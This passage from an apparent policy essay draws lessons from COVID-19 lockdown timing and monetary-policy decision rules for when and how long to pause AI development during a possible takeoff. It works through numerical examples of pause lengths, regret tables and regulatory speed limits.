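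If a week's delay multiplied cases and deaths by five, acting a week earlier would have prevented 80 percent of deaths. The New York figure is close to that, but the 48 and 54 percent figures are consistent with cases doubling only every six or seven days. The fivefold figure describes unchecked growth, and the virus spread more slowly in many places, especially once people began keeping their distance.

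### Did the measures cause the fall?

All these estimates assume that earlier measures would have changed people's behaviour just as much. But many people chose to stay at home before they were ordered to. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared visits to American businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research update drivers of economic decline* adds data from two later periods and again finds a modest effect from the orders.

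Issuing an order a week earlier would not necessarily have made people afraid a week earlier. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the public might have complied less when fewer people understood the risk. Johns Hopkins' review of the preliminary version, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, criticises the model for grouping different measures together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

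However, people's fear was also a late response. Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits fell most where more people had died of COVID, and those people had caught the virus weeks before. Their finding that lockdown orders barely changed how often people went shopping also weakens the case against lockdowns, because it means the orders can't have caused most of the economic damage. Visits to shops are only a rough guide to infections, though, since people also catch the virus at work, at school and in each other's homes.

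The statistician Simon Wood argues in the Spectator that infections in England were probably already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. He bases this partly on redoing Imperial College's analysis, and he doubts the claim that a late first lockdown caused about 20,000 avoidable deaths. If he is right, the mandatory lockdown added less than its supporters think. But the advice of 16 March may then have caused much of the fall in infections, and giving it earlier could still have saved many lives.

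Ferguson's model can't separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the voluntary measures. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, reports in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, that the model moved both a week earlier. The Inquiry's executive summary had attributed the whole benefit to the lockdown. Humpherson also objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that this word was too definite, but said Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence she had heard.

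*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compares places that issued orders at different times. It finds that differences in timing generally changed the date of peak cases and deaths by only about a day, but places that acted especially late took much longer to reach the peak. Orders may achieve much less after a certain point, though other differences between the places could also explain this result.

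### The harm from long closures

Lockdowns did serious harm. Children missed months of school, and businesses closed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry notes that the instruction to stay at home may have discouraged people from seeking medical treatment, and it found that governments gave too little thought to the effects on vulnerable people. Its chair, Heather Hallett, still rejects the view that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, because by then the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life.

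These harms are a strong argument against a long closure, but a weaker one against an early closure. If a lockdown is going to happen anyway, starting it sooner could make it shorter and more effective. However, the 34 days that England might have saved cover only the first wave. An early lockdown would have left fewer people immune, so the virus could have spread quickly again once the lockdown ended. When the UK's four governments entered lockdown, none had a plan for leaving it, and they gave too little attention to a possible second wave.

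### Could milder steps have been enough?

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come before 16 March, when there were fewer cases. The Inquiry also found that a mandatory lockdown had already become unavoidable by the time ministers first considered it. Mild measures can stop being enough as cases grow. For example, a few hundred officials might trace everyone who had met 100 infected people, but not everyone who had met 100,000.

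The autumn of 2020 provides some evidence for this. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. England chose weak restrictions and had to lock down again on 5 November. Hallett thinks a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the longer one. In Wales, ministers received advice to do more on 5 October, but the two-week "firebreak" didn't begin until 23 October. If cases doubled every ten days, for example, they would have more than tripled in between.

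The "might" in the Inquiry's conclusion matters because nobody can test how the spring would have gone with earlier advice. Scotland's success also came from quick, strict measures, so it is better evidence for acting quickly than for using mild measures. That success didn't last. When the more contagious Alpha variant spread that winter, all four governments responded late and returned to lockdown.

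### Countries that acted early

Taiwan acted on very little information. It began inspecting passengers arriving from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day officials there announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Nobody outside China could yet be sure that the disease spread between people. But Taiwan had suffered from SARS, a related disease, in 2003, and had prepared for another outbreak. The inspections would also have done little harm if the alarm had been false.

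New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a national lockdown on 23 March 2020, the same day as the British government. She knew about as much about the virus as British ministers did, but New Zealand had 102 cases and no deaths, while the UK had more than 6,000 confirmed cases and over 300 deaths. New Zealand's lockdown lasted about five weeks, and by early June the country had no known active cases. To act at the same stage, the UK would have had to lock down in early March, before Italy or any other European country had done so nationwide.

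*Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19* compares how many times cases doubled in several countries during the early months of the pandemic. Taiwan had the fewest doublings and the United States had the most, with 14. Fourteen doublings multiply cases about 16,000-fold, compared with 128-fold for seven.

Taiwan and New Zealand are islands that can control their borders fairly easily, so their results don't show what Britain or the United States could have achieved. Early lockdowns elsewhere were less successful. India locked down with 434 confirmed cases and South Africa with 927, both before any recorded deaths, whereas Italy waited until it had 7,375 cases and 366 deaths. India and South Africa still had large epidemics later in 2020. An early lockdown gives a country time, but if the virus is still circulating when the lockdown ends, the epidemic can start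 again. Taiwan and New Zealand used the time to find and isolate nearly every case.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The COVID estimates concern a danger that turned out to be real. They can help people think about how much they would lose by responding late to a takeoff, but not about how likely a takeoff is.

AI capability has also grown exponentially by some measures, and outsiders also see it late. The two delays can be compared by how many doublings fit into each. COVID cases doubled about three times before officials could see the effect of a measure. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which is less time than METR's time-horizon measure of AI capability takes to double, even at the fastest recent rate. So at present, evaluators have more time relative to AI's growth than officials had relative to the virus's. A takeoff would reduce that advantage by shortening the doubling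 time.

Mild measures may stop being enough for AI, as they did for COVID, because a government can supervise a few companies much more easily than thousands of people who have downloaded a dangerous model.

But epidemiologists had much better data than AI researchers have. They could count cases and deaths, and twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many deaths. Within weeks, they corrected their early mistake about the doubling time. AI researchers can estimate how fast models improve at particular tasks, but they have no similar way to convert that improvement into expected harm.

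Governments could also watch the epidemic reach other countries first. Italy locked down nationally two weeks before Britain did, and its overcrowded hospitals showed what was coming. Countries might similarly learn from a serious AI accident elsewhere, but a permanent loss of control could affect every country at once.

Governments could repeat lockdowns and learn from each one. By the time the Delta variant appeared in 2021, all four UK governments had learned to delay reopening while more people got vaccinated. Lockdowns also brought infections back down, so a late one could undo some of the effects of delay. By contrast, if developers pause AI development six months too late, a longer pause gives people more time to make existing models safe, but it doesn't remove the capabilities those models gained in the six months.

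The largest difference between the epidemic and an AI takeoff is competition. A country that locked down, as New Zealand did, didn't risk losing lasting power to countries that let the virus spread. A developer or state that pauses AI development alone could lose such power to its rivals, so acting early can do more harm in AI than it did in the epidemic, even if acting late is just as dangerous.

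## Gradual steps and early insurance in monetary policy

A government imposes a lockdown a few times at most, but a central bank decides every six weeks or so how far to move an interest rate. It usually moves the rate by a quarter of a percentage point and can change course at the next meeting. It also has to act on unclear evidence, because inflation figures measure past price changes and a rate change can take a year or more to have its full effect. Economists have therefore studied in detail when uncertainty is a reason to do less and when it is a reason to do more.

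### Brainard's smaller step

The economist Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who wants to move an outcome by an amount y*. The policymaker moves an instrument, such as an interest rate, by P, and each unit of P moves the outcome by a. Nobody knows a exactly, but it has a mean of ā and a variance of σ². The average squared miss is then

(āP − y*)² + σ²P²

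The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the unpredictability that the step itself adds, which grows with the square of the step. The total is smallest when

P = āy*/(ā² + σ²)

A policymaker who knew that a equaled ā would choose y*/ā. One who was uncertain about a would take only a fraction of that full step, ā²/(ā² + σ²). If the standard deviation σ is half the mean ā, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. If σ equals ā, it is 50 percent.

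Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and each one-point increase in the interest rate lowers it by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Raising the rate by 4 points would hit the target on average, with an average squared miss of 1. Raising it by 3.2 points would leave inflation 0.4 points too high on average, but the average squared miss would fall to 0.8.

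This argument applies only to uncertainty about the instrument's effect. If the bank knows the effect of a rate rise but not the size of the inflation problem, it should respond in full to its best estimate of the problem. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, credit that result to Henri Theil.

Central bankers often cite Brainard to justify moving slowly. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Dupraz and colleagues also quote Jerome Powell, who as head of the US Federal Reserve compared policy to a medicine of unknown strength, which doctors should start at a smaller dose. Brainard's model has only one step, but *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best. Committees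 may also have a worse reason for moving slowly, since the need for consensus favours the status quo.

### When caution backfires

Caution can be a mistake if nobody knows how long a problem will last. Suppose inflation is 4 points above target, and either half or nine-tenths of that excess will remain next year. Next year's excess will be 2 or 3.6 points, a range of 1.6. If the central bank had halved the excess at the start, it would be 1 or 1.8 points, a range of 0.8. A strong early response therefore reduces both inflation and uncertainty about future inflation. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, showed that uncertainty about how long inflation will persist can make a more aggressive response best, while uncertainty about other features of the economy makes a weaker one best. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the idea to Roger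 Craine in 1979.

Another reason to act early is that central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero later, because people would hold cash instead. *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era* (Reifschneider and Williams, 1999) describes how this limit can lead to a deflationary spiral. If inflation falls while the interest rate is stuck at zero, the real cost of borrowing rises. People then spend less, which lowers inflation further and raises the real cost of borrowing again. Past a certain point, ordinary monetary policy can't stop the spiral.

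Reifschneider and Williams simulated the American economy under different rules for setting interest rates. With an inflation target of zero, rates were at their lower limit 14 percent of the time under a standard rule and 31 percent of the time under a more aggressive one. Yet the aggressive rule cut the standard deviation of output from 3.6 to 2.4 percent, because strong responses kept the economy out of the worst slumps. They also suggest cutting rates before the limit is reached, though they only illustrate this and don't simulate it.

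Earlier work may have underestimated how often central banks would run out of room to cut interest rates. It found that with an inflation target of 2 percent, a standard policy rule would hit the lower limit on rates 5 percent of the time. *Monetary Policy Strategies for a Low Rate Environment* (2019) cites a later estimate of up to a third of the time, which is higher partly because normal interest rates had fallen.

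Caution can also fail because other people anticipate it. Suppose the economy weakens and the bank plans to cut its rate by only 80 percent of what is needed, accepting that inflation will end up 0.2 points too low. Businesses that foresee this raise their prices more slowly, which pushes inflation down further and forces the bank to cut again. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. In their simplest model, the bank ends up making the full cut anyway, and inflation is 0.25 points too low instead of 0.2. The bias applies only to shocks that businesses foresee, and the bank can avoid it by committing in advance to respond in full.

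Some economists use robust control, choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. This usually leads to stronger action than Brainard's rule. But Dupraz and colleagues cite work by Gadi Barlevy showing that the result depends more on the situation than on the method, and that planning for the worst case can lead to a smaller step.

### Insurance against unlikely disasters

Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, described his approach as risk management. In *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2004), he explained that a central bank should consider the whole range of possible outcomes and how bad each would be, instead of acting only on the most likely forecast. It might then choose a policy that does slightly worse if the forecast is right but much better if it is wrong.

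Greenspan's main example is from the autumn of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts. The American economy was growing well and would probably have kept growing without help. The Federal Reserve still cut its rate three times, by a total of three-quarters of a percentage point, because the default had a small chance of causing a severe financial crisis. The most likely harm from the cuts was somewhat higher inflation, which didn't worry Greenspan much at the time. By May 2000 the Federal Reserve had reversed the cuts and raised the rate to 6.5 percent.

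In 2003, the Federal Reserve again kept rates lower than its forecasts justified, this time as insurance against falling prices. Greenspan thought in 2004 that this approach had worked well. Some economists, including John Taylor, later argued that rates had stayed too low for too long and had contributed to the housing boom that ended in the financial crisis. If they are right, the policy did much more harm than was apparent in 2004.

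Greenspan sometimes opposed early action. He refused to raise rates sharply to burst the stock market bubble of the late 1990s because he thought nobody could predict the effects of such a drastic step. He preferred to limit the damage after the bubble burst. His reasoning was close to Brainard's, and it is consistent with the 1998 cuts because a small cut was a familiar step with a modest downside.

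The Federal Reserve cut rates as insurance again in 2019. Although unemployment was very low, it made three quarter-point cuts because of trade disputes and slower growth abroad. The pandemic began a few months later, so nobody can tell whether the economy would have needed those cuts. They also left the Fed with three-quarters of a point less to cut in March 2020, when it lowered its rate almost to zero.

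### Too early in 2011, too late in 2021

The European Central Bank raised its main rate in April and July 2011, from 1 to 1.5 percent, because inflation had risen above its target. Much of that inflation came from energy prices and soon faded. The euro area's debt crisis was getting worse, and the region fell back into recession later that year. The bank had reversed both rises by December. Economists widely regard the rises as a mistake, although the debt crisis and government spending cuts probably did more harm.

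Ten years later, central banks made the opposite error. Many officials expected the inflation of 2021 to pass quickly. The Federal Reserve didn't start raising rates until March 2022, when prices were rising by about 8 percent a year, and the ECB waited until July, when the figure was almost 9 percent. The banks' own promises to keep rates low for a long time had contributed to the delay. Business Today's *Economist stresses forward monetary guidance could trap central banks* (2023) reports former policymaker Athanasios Orphanides's view that such a promise constrains a bank when it needs to raise rates quickly.

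In August 2022 Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, gave a speech on the choice between caution and determination, *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (Schnabel, 2022). She said that Brainard's rule fails in two cases: when rates are near their lower limit and when nobody knows how long inflation will last. She admitted that most central bankers had underestimated its persistence. She was also worried about trust, because consumers' medium-term inflation expectations had risen on average from 3 percent to almost 5 percent within a year. Finally, she argued that a late response would cause more unemployment than in the 1980s, since economies had become less sensitive to interest rates.

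Schnabel endorsed advice from the economist Carl Walsh that central banks should assume inflation is persistent, because underestimating its persistence does more harm than overestimating it. The ECB raised its rate by three-quarters of a point twelve days after her speech. But this assumption also makes mistaken rate rises more likely. In 2011, it would have supported the increases that the ECB soon had to reverse.

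The late response also did less damage than Schnabel had feared. American unemployment stayed below 4 percent and inflation fell sharply as the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five points in sixteen months. But people still faced much higher prices, and inflation fell partly because supply problems eased, which central banks couldn't have counted on.

### Applying the results to an AI pause

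None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying their results to a pause is only an analogy. The closest work on AI borrows different ideas from economics. For example, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts international banking rules and proposes tightening safety requirements when AI capabilities advance quickly and relaxing them in calmer periods. The paper acknowledges that its indicator alone isn't enough to distinguish a real acceleration from a competitive race, and notes that bank regulators have a similar problem when lending grows quickly.

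Suppose people want a pause to produce 10 units of safety progress. A month of pausing produces either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal probability, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If they knew the figure was 1, they would pause for ten months, but under Brainard's rule they would pause for eight.

This supports small steps when people don't know what a pause will achieve. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof also prefers a slowdown to an absolute pause, arguing that nobody can time a pause precisely. But Brainard's model assumes that half a step has half the effect. Pacing may work roughly like that, while half an international agreement might achieve nothing or hand the lead to whoever didn't sign.

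By contrast, Theil's result implies that uncertainty about whether a takeoff is under way is no reason to do less than the best estimate requires, provided people can adjust the size of the step. If they can only choose between a full pause and nothing, the decision depends instead on whether their credence in a takeoff exceeds the threshold for pausing.

Falling leverage would work like the lower limit on interest rates. In the same example, suppose people learn during a first pause how much safety progress each month brings. They can then extend the pause if necessary, but they can't recover the time lost if it was too long. The best length for the first pause depends on how long an extension they could still enforce.

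| Longest extension people could enforce later | Shortest first pause that gives the best result |
|---|---|
| 20 months | a brief trial |
| 16 months | 4 months |
| 10 months | 7 months |
| None | 8 months |

Losing leverage is therefore a reason to pause earlier, but in this example it never justifies pausing for more than the eight months that Brainard's rule gives for a single decision. The table also assumes that people learn quickly from a short pause. OpenAI's two-week pause revealed little about what a long one would achieve, so people might have to make the later decision with almost as little information as the first.

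The best length for a pause changes again if its effect depends on whether there is a takeoff. Brainard noted that this kind of connection can reverse his rule. Suppose a takeoff is 50 percent likely and would require 20 units of safety progress, and that none is needed without one. If each month of pausing produces 1.5 units in a takeoff and 0.5 otherwise, the best pause is 12 months. With those two figures swapped, it is four months. A rule such as the nine-month lag, which slows companies most when AI is speeding up their research, fits the first case. A pause that becomes harder to enforce as a takeoff advances may fit the second, which is another reason to start it before enforcement weakens.

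The acceleration at Anthropic could be a one-time jump, which may fade as the energy price rises of 2011 did, or a loop that will persist. Under Söderström's result, not knowing which is true favours a stronger early response than Brainard's rule alone would, though the ECB's experience is a reason not to simply assume the worse case.

Companies could also undo a cautious policy, as businesses do in the cautiousness bias. If they expect regulators to take only small steps, they may order more chips and sign longer contracts, leaving regulators with a larger compute overhang and a harder job later. A credible commitment would help, but Orphanides's warning applies to promises that fix dates or limits regardless of what happens, so it is safer to commit to a way of responding to evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit which changes as information arrives gives the best worst-case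 guarantee in their model. Regulators would also have no reason to abandon it later, so it would work even if they couldn't bind themselves in advance.

Brainard's rule also depends on the policymaker's goal. Gan considers a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is but must keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling. In Gan's scenario, a company using all its computing power for safety research would need at least 17.2 months to meet the ceiling for the most capable model, and the regulator can allow 30 months for the whole takeoff. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could meet both limits. When the limit on risk is fixed, a policymaker therefore has to use an instrument more if it is weaker, whereas Brainard's policymaker would accept missing the target by more.

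The most disputable assumption is that falling short and overshooting are equally bad. Squared error penalises a pause that achieves 2 units too little as much as one that achieves 2 units too much. If falling short is three times as bad as overshooting by the same amount, the best pause in the first example rises from eight months to ten, and there is no longer a case for a smaller step. If falling short is ten times as bad, the best pause is almost 14 months. If overshooting is three times as bad, the best pause is about seven months.

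Central banks have some reason to treat acting too early and acting too late alike, because they can usually correct both errors. The ECB undid its rate rises within months, and the Federal Reserve made up for its late start with larger steps. If acting too late on AI led to a permanent loss of control, nobody could correct it.

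## Decision rules that need no agreed probability

Brainard's rule and the threshold credence both require probabilities. People who have seen the same evidence about AI disagree about those probabilities, so a government that waited for agreement might never act.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) describes rules for choosing without an agreed probability. People list their options and the possible states of the world, then say how good each option would be in each state. They discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Choosing among the rest is harder. Manski claims only that such rules lead to a reasonable choice, since nobody can identify the best option without knowing the true state.

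### Loss and regret

Under minimax loss, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome they could have achieved in the same circumstances.

In the example below, the losses for continuing and pausing come from the earlier threshold calculation and are measured in points of catastrophe risk. In a takeoff, a pause loses 41 points, 40 from the remaining risk and 1 from the delay. The figures for limiting the pace are made up.

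| Option | Loss, no takeoff | Loss, takeoff | Regret, no takeoff | Regret, takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 75 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Limit the pace | 2 | 50 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Pause | 6 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

People who follow minimax regret would pause, because pausing has the lowest maximum regret (6, in the last column). People who follow minimax loss would also pause, because the largest loss from pausing is 41, compared with 50 or 75 for the other options.

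The two rules give different answers if false alarms are more harmful. If an unnecessary pause lost 12 points, the largest regret from pausing would be 12, so minimax regret would lead to limiting the pace, where the largest regret is 9. Minimax loss would still lead to a pause until an unnecessary one lost more than 50 points, because the loss from a false alarm doesn't affect that rule's answer as long as a takeoff is worse. Minimax regret is therefore more useful for a decision that can go wrong in both directions.

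However, with only two options and two states, minimax regret isn't neutral about probabilities, because it always gives the same answer as a credence of 50 percent. In the table, pausing loses 4 more points than limiting the pace if there is no takeoff and saves 9 if there is one. By expected value, pausing is therefore better at any credence in a takeoff above 31 percent, including 50 percent. People with credences of 35 and 90 percent would both pause and don't need a special rule to agree. Under minimax regret, someone with good reasons for a credence of 10 percent would have to pause against their own judgment.

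### Options and scenarios that change the answer

A well-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose the government could also subsidise frontier research. This would gain 4 points without a takeoff, because benefits would arrive sooner, but lose 90 in a takeoff. The best result without a takeoff is now a gain of 4, so the regret of an unnecessary pause rises from 6 to 10. The largest regrets become 34 for continuing, 9 for limiting the pace, 10 for pausing and 49 for the subsidy. The rule now favours limiting the pace over pausing, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

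In a negotiation, this could let an opponent defeat a pause by proposing an extreme option that nobody intends to adopt. Minimax loss doesn't have this flaw, because each option's score depends only on its own worst outcome.

Manski defended rules like minimax regret in *Actualist Rationality* (2011). He argued that people should try to do well in the choice they actually face, and needn't be consistent with what they would have chosen in other situations. This defense is reasonable for a doctor with a fixed set of treatments, but less satisfying for governments, which can argue indefinitely about which options are available.

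The list of possible states matters just as much. Suppose the list also includes a takeoff in which a pause hands the lead to a reckless rival, with losses of 60 for continuing, 65 for limiting the pace and 80 for pausing. The largest regret of a pause rises to 20, and limiting the pace becomes the best choice under both rules. This holds even if almost everyone thinks the new scenario has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because neither rule gives less weight to unlikely states.

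Manski would let researchers draw up the list of scenarios, using data and credible assumptions, and let society decide how to value the outcomes. With Sanstad and DeCanio, he applied minimax regret to climate policy, where dozens of groups run different models and nobody can show which is best. Researchers could treat each rival model of AI research as a separate scenario. Climate scientists can at least test their models against past temperatures, but there has been no takeoff to test models of AI research against. People who disagree about a takeoff would probably also disagree about which scenarios are credible enough to include.

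### Mixed choices and triggers

People can sometimes reduce their largest regret by dividing their efforts between two options. If the only options were continuing and pausing, the best division would be 85 percent pausing and 15 percent continuing. The regret would then be 5.1 points whether or not a takeoff was under way, compared with a largest regret of 6 for a full pause. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for the regret under the best division, which is the product of the two options' largest regrets divided by their sum, here (34 × 6)/(34 + 6).

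A health service can give 85 percent of its patients one treatment and the rest another, because one patient's treatment doesn't affect the others. A government can't split AI companies this way, because if it paused 85 percent of them and one of the rest caused a catastrophe, everyone would be affected. It could instead draw lots, with an 85 percent chance of pausing them all, but would find that very hard to defend in public.

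Minimax regret is more helpful for choosing a trigger. When people will act on a future sign, their regret in each state is the chance that they choose wrongly times what they lose by it. The sensitive trigger in the earlier example misses 10 percent of takeoffs and goes off in 30 percent of situations without one, so its regret is 0.1 × 34 = 3.4 points in a takeoff and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 without one. The strict trigger misses 40 percent of takeoffs, so its regret in a takeoff is 13.6. Under this rule, people who can't agree on a credence would choose the sensitive trigger, even over an immediate pause.

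This assumes that a pause is just as effective after the trigger goes off. If the delay loses 5 of the 34 points, the regret of the sensitive trigger in a takeoff rises to 7.9, and an immediate pause is better again. The two options break even when the delay loses about 3 points. People can therefore choose between them without agreeing on the probability of a takeoff, but they have to agree on how quickly a pause becomes less effective.

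### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators also have to make rules without knowing what companies know or how much the companies stand to gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the best rule for a regulator in that position. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and can't reverse the decision. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its effect on society grows with its scale. The company gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm, so it is willing to take more risk than is best for society. It also knows at least as much as the regulator.

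Suppose full-scale use of a new technology would gain society 10 a year if the technology is beneficial and lose it 30 a year if it is harmful. The company would gain 20 a year or lose 15. The chance of harm is 20 percent, and everyone will learn the truth after one year. Over two years, starting at once and continuing throughout is worth 4 to society on average, while waiting a year and then deciding is worth 8. The company would rather start at once, because that is worth 26 to it on average and waiting is worth only 16.

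The solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. In this example, the cap is zero in the first year. In the second year, it rises to full scale if the technology has proved beneficial and otherwise stays at zero. The company pays no tax below the cap and may never exceed it.

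Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. One is that no other combination of taxes and limits gives society a better worst case, across everything the company might know and however much it might gain. If the company knows no more than the regulator, society can do no better than if the regulator controlled the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit does guarantee that much. A company that goes right up to the limit does what the regulator would have done. If a company goes slower, it must find caution worthwhile even with its appetite for risk, so caution is better for society too.

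The other theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. It shows that, among the rules with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace. A regulator that fixed its limits five years ahead would be tempted to break them when new evidence arrived. The adaptive limit already matches the regulator's best choice on the evidence so far, so changing it would gain nothing. A regulator could also pay companies to go up to the limit. But a company that privately discovered a danger would then be less willing to stop, so the regulator would later want to withdraw the payment.

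These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has a single company with no rivals, the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly, and the company is never more cautious than society. The regulator also has to assign a probability to the technology being harmful. In the example, the first-year cap should be zero only if that probability is above about 14 percent. The theorems therefore remove the need to agree about what companies know and want, but people who disagree about the danger will still disagree about where to set the cap.

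### Two promises that may conflict

Gan examines two promises that a regulator might make together. The first is to cap the monthly hazard, much as the AI Futures Project proposes. The second is to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development, so that a rival can't overtake. Whether the regulator can keep both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan requires a guarantee that holds at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out, without assigning probabilities to those levels.

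He measures productivity against a reference value, the fitted productivity, at which a month of safety research on the usual scale removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He chose this value so that a year's pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

His ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard starts at about a tenth of that level, passes it in month 13 of an 18-month takeoff, and reaches 1.2 a month at the end. A regulator that waited until the hazard reached the ceiling before acting would have five months left in the takeoff.

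Four steps show how productive safety research has to be:

1. Without any safety research, simply operating the most capable model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times.
2. At the fitted productivity, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research can halve the hazard every 2.94 months at best.
3. The research therefore takes at least 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months.
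4. The takeoff may last 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If research is only a times as productive as the fitted value, it takes 17.2/a months. That fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57.

Below 0.57, no policy can meet both guarantees. The actual minimum is higher, because a company can't spend all 30 months on safety research and still have time to build the model.

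### Learning first

Gan then describes a policy that can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research, so they neither improve their models nor serve customers. They then follow the full-speed path exactly a year late. By then, this takes only an eighth of their computing power, and they put the rest into safety research. The hazard never exceeds the ceiling and reaches it only at the end.

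| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Loss of five-year services | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning first | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% | 8% |

At full speed, the risk in Gan's main scenario is 75 percent. The last row describes a cheaper version of the policy, in which companies continue to serve customers after the learning period. A regulator that could rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted value could cut customers' losses by about two-thirds. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the research more productive.

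The risk is low because Gan's policy keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

A ceiling can even raise the risk if safety research is weak. Gan simulates a regulator that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling, however long that takes. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted estimate, this delays progress by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months. With the 52-month delay, if the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, enforcing the ceiling raises it to 95 percent, because people live with dangerous models for years. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would instead lower the risk by 15 points, with a delay of only 12 months. But if safety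 research achieved nothing, those minimum shares would also raise the risk, by about 5 points.

Learning first is also less effective if early lessons don't carry over to later models. If half of the knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. A similar worry motivates Bostrom's late pause.

Gan also tests when to begin a simpler 12-month pause, in which companies continue to serve customers and move their capability research to safety. If all knowledge carries over and research productivity stays constant, pausing at the start is best. Under assumptions that favour waiting, where half of the knowledge is lost and research productivity triples as models improve, the best time to begin is month 9. The risk of catastrophe is then 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent for a pause at the start.

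### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's formulas hold for any inputs, but the figures 0.57, 0.69 and 8 percent all depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Gan models the rival only as a fixed limit on delay, but a real rival might speed up when it saw the leader stop. He also assumes that the regulator can measure the hazard and that companies obey the rule. Obedience is doubtful under the policy that needs a productivity of only 0.69, because a company would have no customers for 30 months.

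If the takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, the two limits on productivity fall to 0.50 and 0.59. Keeping both promises becomes somewhat easier, but customers get nothing until month 48, so they lose 43 percent of five years of services instead of 13 percent.

Gan also reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69 each time, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. At a 10 percent risk, the ceiling is 0.0037 a month. If it stayed at 0.0492, the same four steps would give a minimum productivity of about 0.21. Someone who thinks a takeoff is much less dangerous than the AI Futures Project does can therefore be more hopeful that a regulator could keep both promises, even if safety research is weak.
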